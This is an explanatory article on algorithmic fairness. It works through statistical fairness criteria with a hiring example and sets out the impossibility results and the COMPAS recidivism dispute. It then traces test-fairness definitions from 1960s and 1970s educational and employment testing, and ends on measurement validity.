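# Concepts from political philosophy, education and hiring research in algorithmic fairness

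## Statistical criteria of fairness and a worked hiring example

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how computer models that score or sort people should treat different races, sexes and other groups. Employers use these models to shortlist applicants, lenders to decide on loans, universities to rank candidates, and courts to judge who can safely be released on bail. Since the early 2010s, computer scientists have proposed many conditions that a fair model should meet. Most are statistical conditions that compare rates of selection or error between groups. The best-known ones conflict, and a bank or a court cannot decide by mathematics alone which to give up. Researchers have therefore turned to older fields. Political philosophers have theories of equal opportunity and of what a society owes its worst-off members. Psychologists who study school and employment tests had worked out closely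 related statistical conditions by the 1970s. Economists and sociologists study how discrimination arises and how institutions measure people.

### How a model selects people

A firm receives more applications than it can read. It gathers records of what it knew about past employees when they applied and how well they went on to perform. A learning algorithm uses these records to find which features go with good performance. The outcome the model learns to predict is the target variable, Y, which is 1 for a person who would do the job well (a "qualified" person) and 0 for everyone else. The model gives each new applicant a score, R, usually an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. The firm sets a threshold and invites everyone whose score is above it, and this yes-or-no choice is the decision, D.

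Every decision falls into one of four categories. A true positive is a qualified applicant whom the firm selects, and a false negative is a qualified applicant whom it turns away. A false positive is an unqualified applicant whom the firm selects, and a true negative is an unqualified applicant whom it turns away. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the firm selects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. Raising the threshold generally lowers both the TPR and the FPR, so a firm that raises it to avoid bad hires will generally lose some good ones too.

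In formulas, the variable A stands for a person's group and takes the values a and b. Deleting A from the data gives little protection against discrimination. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features, such as a first name or postcode, may carry the same information, and often do. Researchers therefore keep A and compare results between groups.

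Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply. Sixty applicants from A and 30 from B are qualified. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the screen passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 12 | 6 |
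| Unqualified and selected (false positives) | 8 | 14 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 32 | 56 |
| Selected in all | 56 | 38 |
| Qualified among the selected (PPV) | 86% | 63% |
| Qualified among the rejected | 27% | 10% |

### The criteria

Independence, also called demographic or statistical parity, holds when the firm selects the same share of each group: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b), or D ⊥ A. It fails in this example because the firm selects 56% of one group and 38% of the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the criterion well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

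Selection can be careless even when selection rates are equal. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) made this objection early on. In the example, the firm could use its screen on group A and pick 56 people from group B at random. Independence would hold, but only about 17 of the 56 people selected from B would be qualified, and about 13 qualified people from B would be passed over. Hardt and colleagues also object that independence rules out even a perfect screen, which would select 60 people from A and 30 from B.

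Separation avoids both problems by comparing only people with the same true outcome. It holds when P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 1 and y = 0, or D ⊥ A | Y. The screen in the example satisfies it, with true positive rates of 80% and false positive rates of 20% in both groups. Hardt and colleagues proposed the criterion as "equalized odds". A perfect screen always satisfies it, and a firm whose model predicts badly for one group has a reason to collect better data on that group. A firm whose scores violate separation can also correct its decisions by setting a different threshold for each group and, if necessary, deciding some cases at random. Hardt and colleagues called the half of the criterion that concerns qualified people "equal opportunity". Philosophers use that phrase for a much broader ideal of fair competition for positions, so "equal true positive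 rates" is the safer label.

Sufficiency reverses the comparison by conditioning on the decision. It holds when P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = b) for d = 1 and d = 0, or Y ⊥ A | D. The condition for selected people (d = 1) is called predictive parity and means equal PPVs. Both conditions fail in the example. A manager who knows that 86% of the shortlisted people from group A are qualified, but only 63% from group B, has an incentive to consider an applicant's group again after the screen.

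The same criterion applies to scores, with R in place of D. Among people with a given score, the same share of each group must be qualified. Calibration within groups is slightly stricter because the score must also be correct as a probability, so that P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a. For example, 60% of the applicants with a score of 0.6 should be qualified in each group.

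Decisions based on a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity. Suppose that everyone above the threshold has a score of either 0.6 or 0.9. In group A, 48 of the selected people have 0.9 and 8 have 0.6; in group B, 4 have 0.9 and 34 have 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, the firm can expect 48 qualified people among its 56 selections from A and 24 among its 38 from B, which are the numbers in the table. A selected person from A is more likely to be qualified because the people selected from A have higher scores on average, even though people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified in both groups.

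All of these criteria compare groups. Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee for each person, and proposed that a model should treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) measure how far two applicants x and y differ for the purposes of the job, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a complete one. Let M(x) stand for the probabilities with which the model gives x each possible decision. Individual fairness holds when, for every pair of applicants,

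distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. A sharp threshold usually breaks this rule, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can have chances of 0 and 1. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow the model's decisions to be partly random.

Individual fairness therefore depends on the choice of d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They concede that finding such a measure is among the hardest parts of their scheme, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) still identifies this difficulty as the obstacle to using the idea in practice. Individual fairness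 leads to independence only where the two groups have similar distributions of the traits that d measures.

Individual and group fairness criteria can seem to conflict. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) describes an employer who adjusts a model because it favours men. A rejected man then points out that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns argues that the employer and the applicant are relying on different unstated assumptions about what the selection is for and where the unfairness in it comes from, rather than on rival principles. For example, if women had to overcome more to reach the same qualifications, a measure of similarity could take that into account.

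### Why the criteria conflict

A little arithmetic shows why the screen in the example could not have met every criterion. In a group of N people with base rate p there are N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. Among the selected, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is (1 − PPV)/PPV, and this must equal the number of false positives divided by the number of true positives. Solving for the false positive rate gives an identity due to Chouldechova:

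FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

For group A the right-hand side is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8, and for group B it is 3/7 × 7/12 × 0.8. Both equal 0.2. The first factor differs because the base rates differ, so at least one of the other quantities must also differ.

Suppose the firm also requires a PPV of 86% in group B. If it keeps the true positive rate at 80%, the false positive rate in B must fall to about 6%, with 24 qualified and 4 unqualified people selected. Changing the threshold can't achieve this, because a higher threshold would reject some of the 24. The firm needs a screen that is better at recognising unqualified applicants in B than in A. If it instead keeps the false positive rate at 20%, it selects 14 unqualified people and would need to select 84 qualified ones, but the group has only 30. The remaining option is to accept unequal PPVs, as with the original screen. Chouldechova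 thinks this may be preferable in at least some cases.

Those figures cover only the part of sufficiency that applies to selected people. Sufficiency also requires the share of rejected people who are qualified to be the same in both groups. If A's results stay the same, that share is 27%, and the firm must select fewer than five people from B to meet both conditions.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They combined calibration within groups with two "balance" conditions, which carry the idea of separation over to scores: qualified people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must unqualified people. Call the average for the unqualified x and the average for the qualified y. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified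 people in it, so that in each group

(1 − p)x + py = p.

With base rates of 60% and 30%, this yields two equations, 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. Their only common solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person has a score of 0 and every qualified person a score of 1. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must come from a situation close to one of those two cases. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrived at the scores, so it applies to human interviewers as well as computers.

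The exceptions are much the same for yes-or-no decisions. If group B also had 60 qualified applicants, the two columns of the table would be identical, and independence, separation and sufficiency would all hold. A perfect screen satisfies separation and sufficiency whatever the base rates. A screen that never passes an unqualified person but misses some qualified ones can have the same PPV and error rates in both groups, but it will still fail sufficiency among the people it rejects if the base rates differ.

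Independence is harder to combine with the other criteria. In a group with base rate p, the firm selects a share of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If separation holds and base rates differ, these shares can be equal only if the TPR equals the FPR, but then the screen passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate and is useless. Shah proves the general case in lecture slides on classification. Calibration also conflicts with independence. The average of a calibrated score within a group equals the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score.

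### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict lay behind the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. Here a "positive" is a warning flag, meaning a medium or high score, so a false positive harms the defendant. The figures in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* show that the scores clearly failed separation. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had been flagged, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Northpointe answered that a flag was about equally reliable for both races.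 ProPublica's own counts support this: 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, so predictive parity roughly held.

Each side had measured correctly by its own criterion. The base rates in the data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and the identity shows that with those base rates, equally reliable flags produce unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level, while keeping the flags equally reliable, would have made the tool miss around 70% of black reoffenders. ProPublica replied to the company that a test that serves judges well can look very different to the defendants it wrongly flags. Whether unequal error rates wrong those defendants is a contested moral question.

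According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in constructing the dataset raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also inflated the PPVs, on which Northpointe based its defence, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

An outside field could help with such a dispute by giving a reason to prefer one criterion. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not provide one because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, it supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. One side can argue that people who will behave alike should get the same score, and the other that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. Deciding which likeness matters requires a fuller theory, such as one of opportunity or desert.

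Research on testing could also help check the data. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted new arrests or charges, but many offenders never face either. Chouldechova cites FBI figures according to which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, every rate in the dispute could be misleading, including the base rates. Testing researchers have spent decades studying the similar problem of whether a test score measures the same thing for everyone.

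Philosophers and social scientists may also give reasons to look beyond these criteria. Independence, separation and sufficiency depend only on the joint statistics of outcome, group and score or decision. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can have the same joint statistics but differ in how the data arose and in what people would intuitively call fair. The hiring table would be the same whether applicants from B had gone to worse schools, the firm had advertised where the best candidates from B never look, or past managers had marked down good workers from B, but the firm would owe the applicants something different in each case.

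## Fair tests and fair selection in educational and employment testing

Many of these criteria are older than algorithmic fairness. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by employers and in programmes that receive federal money, and people immediately asked whether standardised tests broke it. That year a state examiner in Illinois found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, by using a five-minute screening test that took no account of cultural disadvantage. The Illinois Supreme Court found that Myart had passed the test and declined to rule on whether it was fair. Researchers in educational and employment testing tried to define a fair test. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the definitions they proposed from 1966 to 1976 and shows that several are identical to criteria that computer scientists put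 forward after 2011.

In this older work, the score R comes from a test, and the target variable Y is usually a measure such as college grades or job performance. Where a definition needs a yes-or-no outcome, a person counts as qualified if Y is above a chosen pass mark.

### Errors of prediction

Robert Guion, who studied employment tests, wrote in 1966 that discrimination is unfair when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of getting it. This is close to the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues, if two applicants count as similar when their probabilities of success are similar. Guion recognized that an employer learns who succeeds only after hiring them, and so has to estimate each applicant's probability of success with a model. An error in that model could make unequal treatment look equal.

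Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass turned the idea into a selection rule in 1971. The employer chooses the lowest chance of success it will accept, say 70%, and sets each group's cut score where applicants have that chance. The rule concerns only applicants at the cut score. In the earlier example with calibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the lowest-scoring applicants selected from either group had a 60% chance of being qualified, so the firm followed the rule even though its PPVs were 86% and 63%.

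The most influential definition of test bias came from Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service. It uses a regression line, which gives the average college grade expected at each test score. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for members of a group if the line for all students consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for that group. Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 at a certain score, but students from group B with that score average 2.8. A college that relies on the line will turn away people from B who would have done better than some of the students it admits. If one line fits both groups, the test is unbiased in this sense, however far apart the groups' average scores are.

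Cleary compared SAT scores with the grades of Black and white students at three integrated colleges. Most colleges kept no record of race, so at one of the three, two people classified students from identification photographs and checked the result against a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed significantly and the predicted grades for Black students were too high, so by Cleary's definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favour. Cleary cautioned that three colleges could not support a general conclusion.

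In *Test Bias*, Temp (1971) extended the comparison to thirteen institutions, looking especially for cases where predictions suited to white students were too low for Black students. Later research mostly found the opposite. In *Test fairness*, Camilli (2006) cites a review of 49 studies in which admission tests overpredicted the first-year grades of most African American and Hispanic students by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Women's grades were 0.05 to 0.06 points higher than predicted.

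These findings are evidence against the claim that the SAT underrates how well Black students will do at college, but they do not show that college grades are fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased, but less than the grades are. If prejudiced marking lowers Black students' grades, even a perfect measure of what they have learned will overpredict those grades, and that measure will be biased in their favour by Cleary's definition.

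### Selection in proportion to the qualified

Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that selection can be unfair even when the same regression line fits both groups. Suppose one group's average test score is one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) below the other's, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance. If one line fits both groups, the gap in average performance is only half a standard deviation. A high cut score will then exclude far more of the lower-scoring group than one would expect from the difference in performance.

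Thorndike proposed selecting from each group in proportion to the number who would reach a given level of performance. The ratio of selected to qualified people, (TP + FP)/(TP + FN), must then be the same in every group. In the hiring example it is 56/60, or 0.93, for group A and 38/30, or 1.27, for group B. The screen satisfies separation, but by Thorndike's standard it selects too many people from B. To meet his standard with the same 94 places, the firm would take about 63 people from A and 31 from B.

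Thorndike's ratio equals the true positive rate (TPR) divided by the positive predictive value (PPV). The screen has a TPR of 80% in both groups but a lower PPV in B, so the ratio is higher in B. If a firm equalises the ratio while base rates differ, both TPRs and PPVs will generally be unequal across groups, but the TPR gap will generally be smaller than if the firm had equalised PPVs, and the PPV gap smaller than if it had equalised TPRs.

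The standard has two weaknesses. It governs how many people the firm selects from each group, not whether they are qualified, so the firm could meet it by drawing 63 names from A and 31 from B out of a hat. It also depends heavily on the pass mark. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, for any disparity in selection, some pass mark would make it count as fair. If two groups have normally distributed performance with averages half a standard deviation apart, and the pass mark is the higher group's average, then 50% of that group and 31% of the other are qualified, so the lower group's selection rate should be 62% of the higher group's. That figure falls to 42% if the pass mark is one standard deviation higher, and rises to 82% if it is one standard deviation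 lower. An employer could therefore justify selecting fewer people from the lower group by raising the pass mark for everyone.

### Darlington's four formulas

Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions are hard to compare because one concerns predictions and the other concerns numbers of people. In 1971 Richard Darlington restated both as conditions on correlations. Let ρ_AR be the correlation between group and test score, ρ_AY the correlation between group and outcome, and ρ_RY the correlation between test score and outcome. If ρ_AY is 0.2 and ρ_RY is 0.5, the four definitions that Darlington considered give four different values for a fair test:

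1. ρ_AR = ρ_AY / ρ_RY = 0.4
2. ρ_AR = ρ_AY = 0.2
3. ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY = 0.1
4. ρ_AR = 0

For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.2 means that their averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations. The groups in this example therefore differ by 0.4 standard deviations in performance, and the definitions require a gap in test scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 or 0.

Formula 1 expresses Cleary's definition. If a test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, predictions from it halve any gap in scores, so the scores must differ by 0.8 to predict a real performance gap of 0.4. Formula 3 is based on predicting scores from performance. The same performance gap would by itself lead to a score gap of 0.2, and any larger gap means that group membership is related to scores even among people who perform equally well. Formula 2 corresponds to Thorndike's definition, and its value always lies between those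 of Formulas 1 and 3, as their geometric mean. Darlington described it as a compromise and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Formula 4 requires scores to have no correlation with group membership.

The disagreement grows as the test becomes less predictive. If the correlation between test and outcome falls to 0.25, formula 1 requires a correlation of 0.8 between group and score, while formula 3 requires 0.05. If it falls below 0.2, formula 1 has no solution because it would require a correlation above 1. The first three formulas agree only when the test predicts perfectly or when group and outcome are uncorrelated. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later for different fairness conditions.

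Darlington thought that whoever uses the test should decide openly how much performance they would give up to select more people from a disadvantaged group, rather than adopt any of the four. If this amount is k, they would select the people with the highest predicted value of Y − kC, where Y is performance and C is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. If k is zero, they would select the people with the best predicted performance.

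### Conditions on the qualified and the selected

Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, took up the position of an applicant who would succeed if given the chance. By her definition, which she published in 1973, selection is fair when such applicants have the same probability of getting in whichever group they belong to:

P(R > r_a | Y > y\*, A = a) = P(R > r_b | Y > y\*, A = b),

where y\* is the pass mark and r_a and r_b are the cut scores for the two groups. This is the condition of equal true positive rates. Cole called it the "equal opportunity model", and Hardt and colleagues gave the same condition almost the same name in 2016.

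Cole used several hypothetical cases to show how much the choice of definition matters. In one, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The same regression line fits both groups, and the gaps in scores and performance match those in the illustration of Thorndike's argument, so 31% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants could succeed.

| Rule | Minority selected | Majority selected |
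|---|---|---|
| Best predicted performance (Cleary), or equal risk at the cut score (Einhorn and Bass) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Selection in proportion to the qualified (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal true positive rates (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington's rule with k = 0.5 | 20% | 20% |

Cole objected to the first row mainly because it penalises people for the weakness of the test. If a test predicts badly in one group, its regression line is flatter there, so even high scorers get modest predictions and few of them reach the cutoff. Her own rule requires the institution to select more people from such a group, which gives the institution a reason to find a better test. In her examples, replacing Einhorn and Bass's rule with her own moderately reduced the share of selected people who would succeed. In the two cases with the largest effect, that share fell from 88% to 81% and from 81%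 to 75%. In the second of these cases, Einhorn and Bass's rule admitted no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could have succeeded.

Also in 1973, Robert Linn described the condition of equal positive predictive values without recommending it. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick paired equal true positive rates with equal true negative rates, which gives separation, and equal positive predictive values with the corresponding condition for rejected people, which gives sufficiency. They dismissed both pairs as requiring unusual circumstances, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Petersen and Novick wrongly thought equal true positive and true negative rates were possible only with equal base rates. In the hiring example, both rates are 80% in both groups even though the base rates are 60% and 30%.

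The table sets each definition beside its closest modern counterpart.

| Definition | What it requires | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Guion (1966) | Equal chances of a job for people equally likely to succeed | A special case of individual fairness |
| Cleary (1968) | No consistent error of prediction for a group | Sufficiency, if it holds for every group and scores and outcomes are jointly normal |
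| Einhorn and Bass (1971) | Equal chance of success at the cut score | Sufficiency, at the cut score only |
| Thorndike (1971) | Equal ratio of selected to qualified | None |
| Darlington (1971), formulas 1, 3 and 4 | Set values of the group-score correlation | Roughly sufficiency, separation and independence |
| Darlington (1971), formula 2 | Group-score correlation equal to group-outcome correlation | None |
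| Cole (1973) | Equal true positive rates | The same condition |
| Linn (1973) | Equal PPVs | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | Equal true positive and true negative rates | Separation |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | Equal PPVs, and equal shares of unqualified people among the rejected | Sufficiency |

Hutchinson and Mitchell at one point mistakenly list "sufficiency" as a modern name for the pairing of true positive and true negative rates. The formula they give beside it, A ⊥ D | Y, is separation. Darlington's formulas correspond only roughly to the modern criteria because a correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The match is exact only when all the variables are jointly normal, which is impossible when the group variable has two values.

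The definitions without a counterpart include three that Marshall Jones proposed in 1973. One requires a group to have the same share of the top n places in a ranking by test score as in a ranking by later performance. Thorndike's standard differs from calibration, although both involve base rates. Random selection in the right proportions would meet Thorndike's standard but would not make the scores calibrated.

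### Fair tests and fair uses

These researchers also disagreed about whether to judge the fairness of a test or of its use. Cleary and Darlington were assessing tests. A test's developer may not know who will take it or how many places each college will have, and so has reason to want a standard that does not depend on a cut score. Thorndike, Cole and Linn took the test as given and asked how an institution should use it. The same distinction applies to computer models. Calibration is a property of a model's scores, but true positive rates and PPVs also depend on the threshold, so a firm can change them by moving the threshold without changing the model.

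Like Thorndike's camp, Camilli holds that only a selection procedure can be fair or unfair. Even bias in Cleary's sense depends on who takes the test and which outcome it is meant to predict. Camilli also reports two labels from a National Research Council committee. Rules such as Cleary's are "test fair" because they treat people with the same prediction alike, while Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's are "performance fair" because they take account of how many people in each group would succeed.

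The gap between the two can be large in practice. According to research that Camilli cites, white and African American applicants typically differ by one standard deviation on cognitive ability tests for employment, but by about a third of one on measures of job performance. Between 72% and 88% of the minority students whom a policy based only on numbers would have excluded from law school went on to pass the bar exam. A strict cut would therefore have turned away many capable people, but this does not show that the admission test was biased in Cleary's sense, since many of the white applicants below the same cut might have passed too.

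Performance fairness usually requires different cut scores for different groups, so an applicant can lose a place to someone with a lower predicted performance. Thorndike accepted that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups would always conflict in this way. The psychologist Arthur Jensen called every rule that departs from individual predictions a quota. From 1981 the US Employment Service used such a rule, ranking test-takers only against others of their own ethnic group. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

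### Why the research stalled

*The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) explained four of the rival definitions of test fairness in nontechnical language. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its whole March 1976 issue to the subject, after which work on new definitions largely stopped.

Petersen and Novick's lead article in that issue was partly responsible. They argued that Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's rules were inconsistent, because each gives one answer when applied to success and another when applied to failure. For example, if the firm in the hiring example has only 45 places, Thorndike's rule would fill them in proportion to the number of qualified people in each group, with 30 from A and 15 from B. But it seems just as fair to reject people in proportion to the number who are unqualified, which is 40 in A and 70 in B. The firm's 155 rejections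 would then be about 56 from A and 99 from B, leaving 44 places for A and 1 for B. The two versions agree only if the groups have equal base rates or the firm selects exactly as many people from each group as are qualified.

This is a serious objection to Thorndike, who gave no reason to start from the selected rather than the rejected. It is weaker against Cole. She held that people who could do the job have a claim to an equal chance of getting it, and unqualified people have no matching claim to an equal chance of rejection.

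Petersen and Novick's alternative was to maximise expected utility. The institution puts a value on each of the four possible results, U(TP), U(FP), U(FN) and U(TN), and selects an applicant with probability p of being qualified if

p × U(TP) + (1 − p) × U(FP) > p × U(FN) + (1 − p) × U(TN).

Suppose that hiring a qualified person is worth 2 units more than rejecting them, and hiring an unqualified person is worth 3 units less than rejecting them. The firm should then select anyone whose probability p of being qualified satisfies 2p > 3(1 − p), which means p > 0.6. If society gains an extra unit when a qualified person from a disadvantaged group gets the job, the threshold for that group falls to 0.5. The answer is the same whether the firm counts successes or failures, so the inconsistency disappears. If the values are the same for every group, the result is Einhorn and Bass's rule of equal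 risk.

The method makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to assign the utilities. Camilli considers the method clearly desirable but hard to carry out, because people may never agree on what the utilities should be. Linn had made a similar point in 1976, writing that every definition of fair selection contains values that its users ought to state. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt also traced the definitions to rival ethical positions.

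Some applied work continued. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration from the late 1970s, applied the Thorndike, Cole and Linn conditions to simulated trainees, though it credits the last two to other researchers. It found no statistical reason to prefer any of them and called the choice subjective. The simulation was unlikely to find one because it drew both groups from the same population, and the three conditions conflict only when groups differ.

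Most researchers turned instead to individual test questions and checked whether people of equal ability from different groups did equally well on each one (an analysis of differential item functioning). In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that about thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair, and that the profession and the public often meant different things by fairness. The Association of Black Psychologists had called for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969 because it believed that institutions used them to deny people economic opportunities, and finding that the SAT slightly overpredicts grades does not address that complaint.

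### Lessons for both fields

Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that the first wave of research ended without agreement even on whether fairness should be quantified, and that some of its disputes have returned. Once computer scientists have chosen a definition of fairness, they have more ways to act on it than the earlier researchers had. Caton and Haas sort these methods into those that alter the training data, those that build a fairness condition into the model's training, and those that adjust the model's output. Nearly all the selection rules of the 1970s are of the last kind, because they move the cut scores on a finished test. Test developers could also intervene earlier, for instance by choosing and weighting questions to reduce group differences with little loss of accuracy. In employment testing, they would have to check that the result did not amount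 to adjusting scores by race.

Hutchinson and Mitchell recommend that computer scientists check models feature by feature, as testing researchers check a test question by question. For example, a bank could take loan applicants whom its model rates as equally likely to repay and compare their incomes across groups. A difference would identify income as a feature to investigate, which a gap in overall error rates could not do, though it would not prove unfairness.

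The parallels between the two fields mostly concern the last step, from score to decision. Test developers must also ask whether the questions cover the right skills, whether everyone sat the test under suitable conditions and whether the scoring favoured anyone. The same questions apply to the outcome that a model learns to predict. Thorndike complained in 1971 that earlier discussions had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure" of performance, but most later formulas, and his own, rely on the same assumption. If managers at the firm mark down good workers from group B, Cole's rule gives an equal chance only to the people whom those managers would have rated highly.

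## Whether a score measures the same thing in every group

Test scores and managers' ratings are only indicators of what someone can do or how well they work. Psychologists use the word construct for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as ability or suitability for a job. They infer it from things they can observe, such as answers to questions, and the inference may be sound for one group but not for another. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms that computer scientists study as fairness problems arise because a system measures something other than the construct its developers intended.

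### Reliability and validity

Measurement can go wrong even with something as simple as height. A measured height equals the true height plus an error. Errors from an unsteady hand on the ruler cancel out over many measurements. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with the heights people state on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so even an average over thousands of profiles would overstate the difference between the sexes.

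Random error makes a measure less reliable. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements agree when the construct has not changed. The classical formula, given in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), divides the variance of people's true scores by the variance of their observed scores. A reliability of 0.8 therefore means that random error accounts for a fifth of the variance in observed scores. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whose school used a statistical model to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. He scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

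A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is how far evidence and theory support an interpretation and use of a score, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Peh and colleagues report two main threats to validity, named by the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant to that construct, as when a maths test also tests English.

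Jacobs and Wallach divide the validity of a measure into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with established measures of the same construct? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores correlate with other constructs only as much as they should? |
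| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict other things that ought to go with the construct? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when institutions use the scores, and is that acceptable? |

Their clearest example is from US health care, where hospitals use models to choose patients for programmes that give extra support to those with the greatest needs. Many of the models predict the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's needs. Cost lacks content validity as a measure of need, because it depends on access to care as well as on health. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with similar needs, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. This was a warning about discriminant validity, since Black Americans have much worse health on average.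 Predictive validity failed too, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. A developer who checked only how accurately the model predicted costs could have missed these problems.

Such checks need a sound standard of comparison. COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crime, but that agreement would provide no information about crimes that never lead to an arrest.

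### Fairness as a contested construct

Jacobs and Wallach apply the same analysis to fairness. They call it an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. When two fairness formulas are meant to measure the same understanding, researchers can ask which measures it better. But the formulas may instead express different understandings, and data can't settle that dispute because it is about values.

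They place the COMPAS dispute in the latter category. Predictive parity reflects the idea that a warning flag should mean the same for Black and white defendants, and equal error rates the idea that mistakes should fall on both groups alike. They argue that debating the choice as mathematics hides it from the people it affects most.

This explains why adding more formulas has not ended the argument, but it gives no reason to prefer either understanding. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) find a related problem in fairness benchmarks for generative AI. Developers often don't specify what they mean by unfairness, so their figures may misrepresent it.

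The 2014 edition of the US testing profession's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines fairness as "responsiveness to individual characteristics and testing contexts", so that scores support valid interpretations for their intended uses. According to *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026), the *Standards* describe four common views of fairness: fair treatment during testing, a lack of measurement bias, access to the construct, and valid interpretation of scores. Access to the construct means that people get a proper chance to show what they can do. For example, a blind candidate who receives a maths paper only in print lacks that chance.

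This definition sometimes requires treating people differently, which is where equality and equity diverge. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, Kizilcec and Lee (2020) explain the difference using the example of a new teaching tool. If two groups average 60 and 70 points and the tool adds 5 to both, its effect is equal and the gap stays at 10. To be equitable, the tool must help the lower-scoring group more. Most of the studies they cite found that educational technology widened such gaps.

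Suk adds that equity depends on whether unjust gaps in outcomes shrink, so treating people differently is not enough to achieve it. A computerised test that adapts its questions to each candidate measures ability more precisely, but there is no reason to expect it to narrow a gap between groups. Suk accepts that wanting to narrow the gap is a value commitment.

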